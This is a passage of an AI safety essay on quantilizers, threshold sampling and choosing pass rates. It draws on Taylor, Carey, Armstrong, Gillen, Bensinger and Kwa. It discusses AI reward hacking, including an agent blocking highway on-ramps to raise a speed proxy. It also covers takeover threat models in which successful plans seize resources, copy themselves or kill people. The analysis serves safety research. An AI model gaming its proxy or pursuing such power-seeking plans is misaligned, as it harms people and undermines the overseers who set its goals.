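where A(a) is the probability that the agent chooses *a*. For a threshold sampler that can reach any passing plan, this is log₂(1/q). Sampling from the top half costs one bit, and sampling from the top 1% costs about 6.6. Each extra bit doubles the harm that the bound permits.

A pass rate of one in a million, or about 20 bits, multiplies the permitted harm by a million. The post suggests that a one-in-a-million burrito is unlikely to be dangerous, but this is reassuring only if dangerous burritos are much rarer than that under the learned distribution. As the post warns, if the only printable burritos contain harmful nanotechnology, the machine will certainly print one.

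The measure also counts harmless novelty as a departure. Any new way of making burritos produces burritos that the old way was unlikely to produce, and one concern in the post is that the system could end up paralysed, able to make only near copies of its examples. The bound requires no knowledge of the harm because it relies on a density ratio, but a density ratio cannot distinguish a new recipe from a new poison.

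One commenter on the post noted that its measure differs from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common way to compare two distributions, and thought the post's measure looked harder to hack. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the plans the agent chooses, whereas the post's measure takes the maximum. An average can stay small even when one rare plan becomes much more likely. Consider an agent that samples from the prior 99% of the time and deliberately crashes the market the other 1%. Its KL divergence from the prior is only about 0.05 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the sampler with a threshold of 5. But it crashes the market about 101 times as often as sampling from the prior would, and its expected hidden cost is 10.1, ten times the sampler's.

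### Why a quantilizer gives the best guarantee

Many other agents could stay fairly close to the prior while seeking more reward. Taylor proved that, if the designers know nothing about which plans cause hidden harm, none of these agents can beat a quantilizer on both safety and reward.

Suppose the designers trust only that the hidden costs average at most k under the prior. Carey justifies this kind of assumption by comparing the designer to a teacher, who may leave some requirements out of the instructions but must then demonstrate them properly. Take any agent, and let *b* be the plan with its highest density ratio, r. For all the designers know, *b* has a hidden cost of k/P(b) and every other plan is harmless. The average under the prior is then exactly k, but the agent's expected cost is

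A(b) × k/P(b) = rk.

No other arrangement of the costs is worse for this agent, because none of its plans has a density ratio above r. Its worst-case expected cost is therefore exactly rk. An agent whose highest density ratio is above 1/q has a worse guarantee than a quantilizer with pass rate q. If the agent might follow a plan with zero prior probability, it has no guarantee, because that plan could have any cost without affecting the prior's average.

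The bound on harm is therefore weak for any agent that settles on a single plan. If the prior makes 10,000 plans equally likely, such an agent has a density ratio of 10,000, however sensible its choice. If the designers describe the plans in more detail, splitting each into a thousand equally likely variants, the ratio rises to ten million. A quantilizer's ratio never exceeds 1/q under either description.

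Carey draws the same conclusion about methods that score each action by a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to human behaviour and then choose the highest-scoring one. When the actions form a continuum, each exact action has zero probability under the prior, so always choosing a single action leaves the possible loss unlimited. A penalty for unusual plans may still help in practice, but it doesn't guarantee a bound on harm.

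Among agents whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected reward. The limit caps the probability of each plan a at P(a)/q. The quantilizer gives the top-scoring plan as much probability as its cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. At q = 0.01, the crash has a cap of 0.01 and skilful trading has a cap of 9.99, so the quantilizer gives 0.01 to the crash and the remaining 0.99 to skilful trading. Any other agent gives probability to a worse plan while a better one is still below its cap, so it could raise its expected reward by moving some of that probability to the better plan.

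The worst-case harm depends only on the highest ratio of the agent's probability to the prior's, so filling a cap completely doesn't increase it. This also explains why a quantilizer doesn't skip the very top of the ranking, where the crash is. An agent could sample from the plans between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top 10%. Both bands contain a tenth of the prior's probability, so both multiply the worst-case harm by ten, but the lower band earns less. Skipping the top makes sense only if designers believe that harm is concentrated there, as it is in the trading example. Taylor's result doesn't assume that they know this.

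The two results fit together. For any agent with a highest density ratio of r, the quantilizer with q = 1/r has at least as much expected reward and no greater worst-case cost. If a plan's true value is U − c, that quantilizer guarantees an expected true value of at least

E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is its own expected reward, and no agent with the same highest ratio can guarantee more. But the result concerns guarantees, and an agent that knew something about the hidden costs could easily do better in practice. Nobody would choose the crash in the trading example after reading the last column of the table. The theorem is for designers who cannot see that column.

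### An adversary who places the harm

The same mathematics describes a game. *Another view of quantilizers* starts from Goodhart's law and an agent that has to optimise an unknown objective using only an estimate that is accurate on average over the prior. The designers move first and choose the agent's distribution over plans. An adversary then sees this distribution and chooses which plans the estimate overvalues, subject to a limit on the average error under the prior.

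In the trading example, the adversary with a budget of 0.1 does 0.1 units of damage to an agent that samples from the prior, wherever it places the cost. Against the sampler with a threshold of 5, it can do ten times as much damage by placing a cost of 1,000 on the crash or about 1 on skilful trading, because both plans have a density ratio of 10. Against a maximiser, it does 1,000 units of damage by putting the whole budget on the crash. The costs in the table are therefore a worst case for all three agents.

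The adversary in this game sees the agent's distribution but not the draw. An adversary who saw the draw first could make that plan the harmful one, and randomness would give no protection. The agent's design does not need to be secret, because the game already assumes that the adversary knows P, U and q.

The game is a cautious way to choose a plan when the designers cannot assign probabilities to the possible hidden costs, and they can use it without believing that such an adversary exists. It also suits Goodhart's law, because an agent that searches for high scores tends to find the plans whose scores are too high, much as an adversary would. Its weakness is that real harm often has ordinary causes that designers partly understand. A trading firm knows that very large short positions are riskier for the market than small ones, but it can use that knowledge in the game only through P, U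 or an outright ban on such plans.

If E[U] − k/q is below zero for every q, no agent can guarantee a positive result, and designers who insist on a guarantee should leave the agent switched off.

### Fixing the threshold or fixing the pass rate

The designers can fix τ or q but usually not both, since the prior and the scores determine how τ and q are related. The following table shows the results for the trading example. The third column gives the lowest reward of any plan the agent might draw.

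| What the designers fix | Pass rate q | Lowest reward | Expected reward | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| τ = 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 | 1 |
| τ = 6 | 0.0001 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| q = 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 | 1 |
| q = 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 | 6.0 | 10 |
| q = 0.001 | 0.001 | 5 | 14.5 | 100 |

A fixed threshold guarantees performance, at least as U measures it. Someone who asks for a million dollars gets a plan with an expected profit of a million dollars. But the safety factor 1/q depends on how many of the prior's plans meet the threshold, which the designers may not know. A small increase in the threshold, from 5 to 6, multiplies the expected harm by a thousand.

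With a fixed pass rate, the designers know the safety factor before they know anything about the task. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 loosens the bound at most tenfold. But they don't know how good the plan will be. In a bad year for the market, the top 1% of plans might earn only $50,000, and a quantilizer would still pick one of them.

These failures differ in how easy they are to notice. If a trader earns $50,000 instead of a million, its owners can see the shortfall and decide what to do about it. If it reaches its target by following a plan almost no human would follow, it looks like a success until the hidden harm appears. This is a strong argument for fixing q when a task has serious hidden risks. For a familiar task that human plans often accomplish, a fixed threshold is more convenient and may be safe enough.

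Designers can also combine the two by fixing τ and limiting the number of attempts. Suppose the agent draws up to n plans from the prior, follows the first one that passes, and does nothing if none of them do. The probability that it follows a particular passing plan *a* is

P(a) × [1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹] ≤ nP(a).

The brackets contain n terms, each at most 1, so if doing nothing is harmless, the expected harm is at most n times the prior's, even if nobody knows q. With a limit of 50 draws and a threshold of 5, the trader finds a passing plan 99.5% of the time. With a threshold of 6, it does nothing 99.5% of the time and crashes the market the other 0.5%, so its expected hidden cost is 5 instead of 1,000. The performance guarantee still holds whenever the agent acts, and the agent usually refuses an unreasonable request.

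### Exact sampling and faster search

An exact sampler needs 1/q draws on average. At q = 0.01 that is 100 draws, but having a 99% chance of finding a passing plan takes about 460. The agent also has to score every draw, which for the trader could mean simulating a year of the market.

A quantilizer must also estimate where the top 1% of plans begins. It can draw 1,000 plans from the prior, rank them, and choose at random among the best ten. An unlucky batch may lower the agent's reward, but the bound still holds exactly. Plan *a* appears in the batch 1,000 × P(a) times on average, and the agent chooses each copy with probability at most 1/10, so the chance that it follows *a* is at most 100 × P(a). Best-of-N with N = 100, which draws 100 plans and keeps the best one, has the same limit.

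The number 1/q is therefore both the average number of draws an exact sampler needs and the bound on how much it can multiply expected harm. If only one plan in a trillion accomplishes a task, an exact sampler will need about a trillion draws, and the plan it finds may be a trillion times as harmful on average as a plan from the prior. An agent limited to a million draws can multiply expected harm by at most a million. Limited computing power therefore gives some protection, but only while the agent finds its plans by drawing from P.

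No capable planner relies for long on drawing plans from the prior until one reaches the threshold. A chess program doesn't play random games until it wins one, and a good trading program would start from a plausible plan and improve it. Even if such a search stops at the first plan that reaches the threshold, it can favour some passing plans over others by far more than the prior does, so it isn't just a faster version of the same sampler.

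Suppose the trader draws a plan from the prior and, if the plan earns less than 5, changes it step by step until it passes. Most searches that start from ordinary trading end in skilful trading, but one in a hundred ends in the crash. The probability of a crash is then

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0091.

The expected hidden cost is 9.1, about nine times the limit of 1.0 for an exact sampler with the same threshold. Both agents follow plans that pass the threshold, and their profits would be hard to tell apart. A stronger search, such as one that always moved towards the largest available gain, could do much more harm, because most of its searches might end in the crash.

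Designers can correct for this if they know S(a), the probability that the search produces plan *a*. The agent keeps a passing plan with probability proportional to P(a)/S(a), and otherwise searches again. In the example, it keeps every skilful plan and about 11% of the crashes, which brings the probability of a crash back to 0.001. The correction requires almost no extra searching here, because the agent rarely rejects a plan. But it requires both P(a) and S(a) for each plan the search finds, including the rare and dangerous ones. If the search makes millions of decisions to reach a plan, calculating S(a) means summing the probabilities of all the decision sequences that lead to that plan, which may be harder than finding it.

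Training might provide a weaker version of the bound. While one system learns to find good plans, a second could learn to assign costs to plans so that the first system's average cost exceeds 1/q times the prior's average cost by as much as possible. The designers would penalise the first system for this excess. If the second system can no longer find any excess, the bound holds for every cost function it could have learned. That may be enough for familiar harms, but it gives no assurance about harms too subtle for the second system to represent. Taylor's theorem also covers those subtle harms, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a bound.

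Even a simple attempt to learn the quantilizer's distribution can break the bound. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations of several tasks, and pointed out two sources of error. The networks learn from a sample of human behaviour rather than from the underlying distribution, and they only approximate the top part of it.

In one task, human demonstrators controlled a simulated hopping robot by pressing keys that applied a force of −1, 0 or +1 to each of three joints. The trained agent instead applied the average of the forces its networks predicted. A network that gives equal odds to +1 and 0 produces a force of 0.5, which no demonstrator could have applied. This action has zero probability under the prior, so the theorem does not bound the harm it might do. A force of 0.5 is probably harmless for a hopping robot, but in other tasks the average of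 two safe actions can be dangerous. For example, a car might be able to pass an obstacle safely on either side, but averaging the two routes could steer it into the obstacle.

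## What the bound assumes, and how high to set the threshold

The bound on harm requires that hidden harm is never negative and is small on average under the prior. Either requirement can fail, and even when both hold, the bound doesn't determine where designers should set the threshold.

Carey examined the first requirement in *When to use quantilization* (2019). He defines a *robust reward problem*, in which the true value of plan *a* is

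V(a) = U(a) + I(a).

Here, I is a hidden reward that the agent cannot compute. A hidden cost of 3 means I = −3. The designers know the range of values I can take and that its average under the prior is at least −k. The agent has to choose the distribution over plans with the highest average true value under the worst hidden reward that fits those two facts.

### Hidden rewards that can be good or bad

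Taylor assumes that hidden rewards are never positive. In that setting, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee, E[U] − k/q. Carey reaches different answers for other ranges of hidden reward.

Suppose hidden benefits can be any size, but no plan can do more than L of hidden harm. A maximiser then guarantees the top score minus L. Copying the prior guarantees the prior's average score minus k, and the designers should pick whichever guarantee is larger. A quantilizer is never the best choice, because in the worst case every plan it accepts does L of hidden harm, while benefits on the plans it rejects keep the prior's average hidden harm within k. It can therefore lose as much as a maximiser, but from a lower score. In the trading example, copying guarantees 1.3 and the top plan scores 100, so maximising has the better guarantee if L is below 98.7. A program that trades on a small account and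 cannot borrow might meet that condition. Carey thinks the assumption is unrealistic for AI in general, because an AI's actions could do astronomical harm.

If hidden rewards can be hugely good or hugely bad, only copying has a guarantee. Suppose that one trading plan in 10,000 exposes a fraud at a bank, and that the plan that causes the market crash is just as rare. The fraud plan prevents a billion units of harm but earns nothing, so a sampler with a threshold of 5 never follows it. The crash plan causes a billion units of harm. The two cancel under the prior, so its average hidden reward is zero. But the sampler follows the crash plan one time in a thousand, so it does a million units of harm on average. If both figures were a trillion, the prior's average would still be zero, but the sampler would do a thousand times as much harm.

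Carey thinks this is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, since even ordinary human actions can have complicated effects far into the future. He is somewhat reassured that copying human reasoning is safe, which favours projects such as brain emulation. But a system that does this can at best reason as a person would, at a higher speed.

The guarantee for copying is also very fragile, because it covers only exact copies. A quantilizer that drops the bottom 1% of plans has no guarantee, and neither does a neural network that imitates people with small errors. Since every system that anyone is likely to build fails this test, it isn't much help in choosing among them. A milder assumption is more useful. If no plan has a hidden benefit above g, then subtracting g from every hidden reward makes them all zero or less. Taylor's bound applies to the shifted rewards, and adding g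 back gives

average hidden reward under the sampler ≥ −k/q − g(1/q − 1).

At q = 0.1 the sampler can lose at most 10k + 9g, so losing small hidden benefits is tolerable. The serious problem is tasks where some rare human plans do enormous good.

Carey lists four conditions that a real task must meet. Doing better than a human demonstrator by a small factor, 1/q, must be enough. The demonstrator must have put everything important into either the proxy reward or the demonstrations. The agent must not reduce the frequency of enormous benefits that nobody sees. And the proxy reward must rise steeply enough among the better plans to make leaving the prior worthwhile. In 2019 Carey thought it was an open question whether any important task meets all four.

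A discussion under the post, about choosing teachers by their students' test scores, shows how the limit on k can fail. Picking at random from the teachers above some score works if the group contains a fixed amount of counterfeit performance. But teachers know about the scores, so they might all teach to the test as hard as they can, and then nothing limits k. A prior based on human traders has the same weakness if the traders' bonuses depend on the same profits the agent uses as its score.

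### The best threshold for a known hidden cost

Where hidden rewards are never positive and k is known, finding the best threshold is easy. The quantilizer's guarantee is

E[U] − k/q = (Σ P(a)U(a) − k)/q, summed over the accepted plans.

Accepting one more plan pulls the guarantee towards that plan's score, just as a new exam mark pulls a student's average towards itself. The designers should therefore work down the ranking, accepting each plan that scores above the current guarantee, and stop at the first that doesn't. In the trading example, k is 0.1. Accepting only the crash gives a guarantee of −900. Skilful trading scores 5, which is higher, so the designers accept it and the guarantee rises to 4.1. Ordinary trading scores only 1 and would lower the guarantee, so they stop there, and the best threshold is 5.

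At the best cut-off, the guarantee equals the cut-off score, which gives a compact rule:

E_P[max(U − τ, 0)] = k.

The average amount by which the prior's plans exceed the cut-off τ should equal the prior's average hidden cost. This rule agrees with Carey's account of the extremes. If k is zero, the best cut-off is the top score, so the agent should maximise among the plans that the prior allows. If the proxy reward is nearly flat, or k is large, no cut-off satisfies the rule and the agent should copy. When the plans form a continuum, any k above zero puts the cut-off below the top score, and Carey notes that maximising could be best only in the pathological case where the prior's average proxy reward is infinite.

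But the answer depends heavily on k. The next table gives the average true value in the trading example for three possible hidden costs of a crash.

| Hidden cost of a crash | k | Copying the prior | τ = 5 | τ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.1 | −900 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 | −4.9 | −9,900 |

Maximising is best when k is below about 0.01, a threshold of 5 is best when k is between about 0.01 and about 0.41, and copying is best above that. The profits are the same in all three rows, so the agent cannot tell from its own scores which row it is in.

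Experiments suggest that the best setting often lies between the extremes. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in five simulated environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and an agent that maximised it blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. Instead of sampling plans above a threshold, the agents maximised the proxy minus a penalty for departing from a base policy. The base policy plays the part of the prior, and a stronger penalty has much the same effect as a higher pass rate. The table compares true rewards, where higher is better, using the best strength of one type of penalty.

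| Setting | Base policy | With penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.15 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −11.17 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −47.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.94 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 9.17 | 2.35 |

The middle column has the best result every time, but the researchers found the best strength by measuring the true reward, which designers of a real system can't do. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal by Benjamin Kolb, similarly describes the threshold as a way to balance high reward against typical behaviour, and proposes testing it in environments with planted flaws and a known true reward. Such tests can show that a good threshold exists, but not where it lies in a new task.

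### Choosing a threshold without knowing the cost

In 2017 Armstrong pictured every plan on a plot of hidden cost against proxy reward. In a favourable plot, most plans have mediocre scores and low costs. Fewer plans score better at little extra cost, and fewer still have the highest scores and enormous costs. A quantilizer can work here, but a pass rate set too high lets in too many mediocre plans, and one set too low leaves only the high-cost plans. In an unfavourable plot, every plan with a high score has a high cost. No pass rate helps then, and Armstrong concludes that the designers have chosen a terrible proxy.

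Armstrong also considered accepting every plan that scores within some percentage of the top score. This makes a mediocre result less likely and a disaster more likely. In the trading example, only the crash scores within even 90% of the top. He suggested making such a sampler safer by setting up the task so that an easy, safe plan scores well. The designers could ask for one paperclip, give no reward for a second, and leave steel and simple tools within reach. They know how they would make the paperclip themselves, so at least one safe plan must score well, and many similar plans probably do too. This is sensible, but it limits the agent to tasks that people already know how to do.

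Armstrong returned to the question in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* and concluded that there is no principled way to set q. He draws two possible curves of true value against q. On one, true value collapses at a q that is still safe on the other. If both curves are possible, no single q suits both. A real curve might also have several peaks. Agents that guard against error by assuming the worst have the same difficulty. If such an agent finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, the cautious choice depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

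One commenter replied that a critical point should show up as a large gap in the scores. The trading example has such a gap, between 5 and 100. But the scores measure profit, and harm doesn't necessarily begin where profit jumps.

Designers who can put probabilities on the possible costs can average them, which turns Armstrong's two curves into one. But the average depends mostly on the worst possibilities, which the designers know least about. If they are 99% sure that a crash costs 1,000 but allow a 1% chance that it costs a million, the average cost is about 11,000, and copying becomes the best choice.

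### Measuring the proxy's error

Jeremy Gillen proposed in January 2023 that designers set q by measuring how reliable the proxy is. They would first train a model on plans that people have labelled with their true value, so that it predicts a spread of possible true values for each plan. Testing the model on held-out labelled plans gives an upper limit on its average error over plans from the prior. Finally, they would choose the distribution over plans that does best in the worst case allowed by that limit. In Gillen's toy example with 40 policies, the resulting pass rate falls from 63% to 2% as the information about true value improves.

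This improves on picking q by hand, because better evidence about the proxy automatically permits more optimisation. If the measurement is a simple limit on average error, that limit serves as k, and the best distribution is a quantilizer.

But theoretical bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites an upper bound of about 16% on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits, when the real rate is probably 1.8%. If the trader's designers overestimated k by the same factor, they would use 0.9 instead of 0.1 and conclude that the agent should just copy human traders. A commenter raised the opposite worry, that developers will always be tempted to allow slightly more optimisation than the measurement supports, because each small increase seems harmless, and that one of these increases will eventually do harm.

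Ruling out rare harms also takes many tests. If reviewers check n plans drawn from the prior and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below about 3/n. Even if they knew that no plan does more than 1,000 units of harm, they would need to check about 7,300 plans and find none harmful to show that k is below 0.41, the level at which a threshold of 5 starts to beat copying. Checking only plans that pass the threshold would take roughly a tenth as many reviews, but the result would hold only for that proxy and threshold, whereas a review of the prior can be reused for any task. Either way, the reviewers must be able to recognise the harm, and Gillen acknowledges that training data can cover only outcomes that people can evaluate.

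Another approach uses the correlation, r, between proxy reward and true value among plans drawn from the prior. It gives a guarantee even when hidden rewards can have either sign, a setting in which Carey found a guarantee only for copying. Let u be the sampler's gain in proxy reward over the prior, measured in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the gain in true value that depends on u, r and the χ² divergence from the prior, which is the average density ratio over the agent's choices, minus 1. A threshold sampler has a density ratio of 1/q on every accepted plan, so its χ² divergence is 1/q − 1.

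Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the exact worst case. Applied to a threshold sampler, their formula says that the gain in true value, in standard deviations, is at least

r·u − √(1 − r²) × √(1/q − 1 − u²).

If the prior's proxy rewards follow a bell curve, u depends only on q, and the formula gives a best pass rate for each correlation.

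| Correlation r | Best pass rate q | Guaranteed gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 42% | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | about 20% | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | about 4% | 1.5 |

Below a correlation of about 0.6, no threshold guarantees any gain over copying. Even a nearly perfect proxy justifies selecting no more strictly than about the top 4% of plans, while a very hard task might need one-in-a-million selection.

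The designers now need r instead of k, and r is no easier to find. In the trading example, the correlation between profit and true value is about −0.5, but it would be exactly 1 without the crash. Designers who measured it on 1,000 plans from the prior would have a 90% chance of seeing no crash and concluding that the proxy was perfect. Liu and colleagues say that there is currently no principled way to choose r. In their own experiments, they tried several values and kept the one whose trained policy had the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing.

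### Cutting off the top as well

If the danger is at the very top of the ranking, designers could exclude the top. In his May 2023 LessWrong post *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Alex Altair suggested sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or taking the plan at the 99th.

In the trading example, accepting only plans that score between 5 and 10 removes the crash. The average proxy reward falls from 5.1 to 5.0, the hidden cost falls from 1 to zero, and true value rises from 4.1 to 5.0. The worst-case guarantee falls from 4.1 to 4.0, so the ceiling is worth adding only if the designers distrust high scores. Including the crash lowers the average true value if the crash's own expected true value is below 5, so the designers should exclude a plan scoring 100 if they think it has at least a one-in-ten chance of concealing 1,000 units of harm.

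Setting the threshold very high can backfire even when the proxy's errors are independent of true value. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), model the proxy as true value plus an independent error. If extreme errors are very rare, as with a bell curve, average true value keeps rising with the threshold. If the errors have a heavy tail, making extreme ones much more common, and true value has a lighter tail, an extreme score is almost all error. Average true value then rises at first but later falls back to the prior's level. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar division for language models trained with a KL penalty that keeps them close to an original model.

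In this model the agent never does worse than the prior on average, which is too optimistic for the trader. One commenter objected that independent errors are implausible, and extremal Goodhart describes the more usual failure. For example, a smiling face is good evidence of a happy person, but not in a world filled with smiling dolls. Another comment shows that light tails aren't reliably safe either. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for plans worth between −1 and 1, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. Every plan worth more than 1 is then scored accurately, but under strong selection the average true value levels off at about 1, because overrated ordinary plans far outnumber excellent ones among the selected plans.

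Designers who know how the errors behave can do better than a ceiling, because Bayesian estimation picks out the best plan without randomness. Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *AISC team report*, a study from the AI Safety Camp research programme, did this for several invented error distributions. In one of them, each plan's error had its own spread, and some spreads were very large. Expected true value peaked at a modest score and then fell towards the prior's average, so a very high score was little evidence that a plan was good. However, according to one answer to Altair, the best score can be quite sensitive to small mistakes about the error distribution, especially its tail.

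The same report includes a case called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", in which errors come from several sources with different averages. Expected true value then rises and falls more than once as the score increases, so plans with some middling scores are worse in expectation than plans with higher ones. A ceiling on the score doesn't remove those middling plans, and may remove better ones.

Another answer to Altair is that a ceiling suits ordinary tasks such as stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough. For a task like curing cancer, nearly every human plan fails, and the plans that would succeed are at the very top of the ranking. A ceiling low enough to exclude the dangerous plans could exclude all the useful ones too.

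Plans inside the accepted band can also be harmful. Suppose one skilful trading plan in a hundred uses inside information, earns 6 instead of 5, and has a hidden cost of 200. The band from 5 to 10 still excludes the crash, but the plans in it now have an average hidden cost of 2, which lowers their average true value from 5.0 to 3.0. If designers raised the floor to 5.5 for a little more profit, only the insider-trading plans would remain in the band.

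## Priors over all possible plans

The simplest priors give every possible plan the same weight, or give more weight to plans that take fewer symbols to write down. They contain no information about what people normally do.

### A satisficing engine

In a comment on Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that a powerful AI would kill everyone, one reader proposed a "satisficing engine". It generates candidate plans for a fixed number of cycles and picks at random among those whose estimated utility is above a set level. If no candidate qualifies, it does nothing. The reader assumed that designers will never think of every way an AI could cheat. One dangerous plan that they forgot to penalise is enough to make a maximiser dangerous. The engine would probably choose such a plan only if such plans made up a large share of the qualifying candidates,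 and the reader saw no special reason why they should.

Someone answered, "There is a special reason, and it's called 'instrumental convergence.'" This is the idea that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so plans for very different goals tend to include steps to gain them. The reader accepted this for an engine without any penalties, but considered a case where the designers had penalised every route to great power except cornering the world's grain markets. Plans to corner those markets might then be twice, ten times or a thousand times as common among the candidates as milder plans. The reader thought that general principles of game theory couldn't settle which, and that one would have to know how the particular AI generates plans.

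The reader also suggested having one AI generate plans, a second filter out those that change the world too much, and a third filter out those that people couldn't understand. If dangerous plans outnumber safe ones by ten to one, the filters must catch 90% of the dangerous plans just to give humanity an even chance. To reduce the risk to one in a million, they could miss only one dangerous plan in ten million.

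A later comment identified the engine as a form of quantilization. More exactly, it is a threshold sampler with a limit on the number of draws. Its prior is whatever generates the candidates. The two sides were arguing about this prior, but nobody has specified it.

### The random-plan argument

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI (2023) specifies a prior over all the plans that anyone could write in a formal language, with weights that depend on length. In the usual version of such a prior, each extra bit (a choice between 0 and 1) halves a plan's weight. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random, knowing only that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). He claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

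His first premise is that the goal is very hard. Achieving it usually requires a lot of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. He adds that a plan is more likely to succeed if it also involves gathering as many resources as possible and removing anything that might interfere. People's bodies, and the food, water, air and sunlight they need, are resources, and people might interfere, for example by building a rival AI that follows a different plan.

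Bensinger thinks the vast majority of successful plans are harmful, though he accepts that some are not. His argument doesn't require an AI that hates anyone. He thinks the danger is in the plan itself, whether a machine or people carry it out.

The argument applies to real AI only if, as Bensinger claims, machine learning is on course to produce plans more like random ones than like those of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He concedes in a footnote that neither comparison is a good approximation. In his view, human plans are comparatively safe because they are weak and because the human brain has complicated machinery that AI systems lack. He writes that designers need a system that samples from a much narrower set of plans, some of them still powerful enough to do something important. A threshold sampler with a good prior would be such a system, so his argument is an objection to one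 kind of prior and leaves open whether a better one exists.

### How quickly safe plans become rare

Let s be the prior's total weight on plans that reach the goal safely, and d its weight on plans that reach the goal and do great harm. For a threshold sampler that accepts exactly the plans that reach the goal,

P(harmful | success) = d/(s + d).

| Goal | s | d | Pass rate | Harmful share of successes |
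|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻³ | one in a million |
| Hard | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻¹² | 99.9% |

These numbers are illustrative. Harmful successes are a thousand times rarer for the hard goal than for the easy one, but safe successes are a trillion times rarer, so nearly all the remaining successes are harmful. Bensinger's argument holds only if s falls much faster than d as goals get harder, and his critics doubt that anyone has shown that it does.

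With a fixed threshold, the plan the sampler follows is almost certainly harmful. A quantilizer with a pass rate of 0.001 would choose a successful but harmful plan only about once in a billion runs, and it would fail at the task in nearly all the others. Similarly, the satisficing engine with a million draws would do nothing 999,999 times out of a million.

*The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) builds a small model in which s and d follow from the rules of a game. An agent has to build a row of N toy bricks in N steps while a person is present. At each step, the prior gives a probability of 1/4 to placing a normal brick, 1/4 to placing a wobbly brick, almost 1/2 to doing nothing, and 10⁻²⁰ to pressing a button that kills the person and also places a normal brick. Kwa then considers only the runs that complete the row, as a threshold sampler would.

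If both kinds of brick are acceptable, killing the person helps little and remains unlikely until the row is about 10²⁰ bricks long. In the other version, the person is clumsy and knocks the row over if it contains a wobbly brick. A safe run must then use a normal brick every time, so s falls by a factor of four with each brick. Once the person is dead, either kind of brick works, so d falls only by about a factor of two. The odds of murder therefore double with each brick.

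| Bricks | s | d | Chance of murder, given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.005% |
| 60 | 8 × 10⁻³⁷ | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 4% |
| 65 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 × 10⁻³⁹ | 60% |
| 75 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴² | 99.9% |

For a row of 1,000 bricks, the prior probability of pressing the button would have to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to keep the person reasonably safe. Kwa expects a similar effect from real actions that keep widening an agent's options, such as copying itself onto a thousand servers. An action that helps only once does not have this effect. Kwa also says the model leaves out a lot, including oversight and how the AI searches for plans, and calls it mostly interesting and not directly concerning.

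The doubling depends on a prior that chooses each brick independently. If half of the prior's weight were on the single policy "use normal bricks throughout", s could not fall below a half, and the chance of murder would stay below one in 10²⁰ however long the row was. A prior that reflected a human builder's habits would have much the same effect.

A prior that favours short plans gives "use normal bricks throughout" far more weight than a uniform prior over sequences of actions does, because the plan takes only a few words to state, however long the row is. But "press the button, then use any bricks" is nearly as short, so favouring short plans does not by itself make the probability of pressing the button as low as 10⁻²⁰. Under such a prior, the chance of murder need not grow with the length of the row, but it could be high from the first brick.

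### Which successful plans are short

A commenter on Bensinger's post objected that conditioning on success does not by itself make lethal plans the majority. The commenter guessed that the claim relies on world-takeover plans being robust, so that many slight variations of them also succeed and together outnumber the safe plans. But a takeover plan may also be more complicated than a safe one, and a prior that favours short plans would then give it less weight.

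If a plan works whenever k particular bits are right, whatever the other bits are, its variations have a combined weight of 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose a safe method needs 990 particular bits and a takeover needs 1,000. The safe plans then outweigh the takeovers by about a thousand to one, even though both have endless variations. If the figures were reversed, the takeovers would outweigh the safe plans by the same margin. Robustness helps a plan only by reducing the number of bits it has to get right. Nobody has counted the bits needed to invent whole-brain emulation, and there is no obvious way to do so.

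The same commenter questioned the premise about resources and threats. An agent that maximises its chance of success has a reason to take over the world even if that raises the chance only from 99% to 99.99%. A sampler has no such reason, because learning that a random plan succeeded multiplies the plan's weight by its chance of success, which raises the takeover's weight relative to the safe plan's by only about 1%. The effect is large only if safe plans hardly ever work. If a safe plan has a one-in-a-million chance and a takeover usually succeeds, the takeover's relative weight rises by a factor of nearly a million. Bensinger chose a goal for which he thinks something like this is true. The commenter concluded that the danger from an AI that takes the first good-enough plan it finds is an empirical question about which plans it tends to find first.

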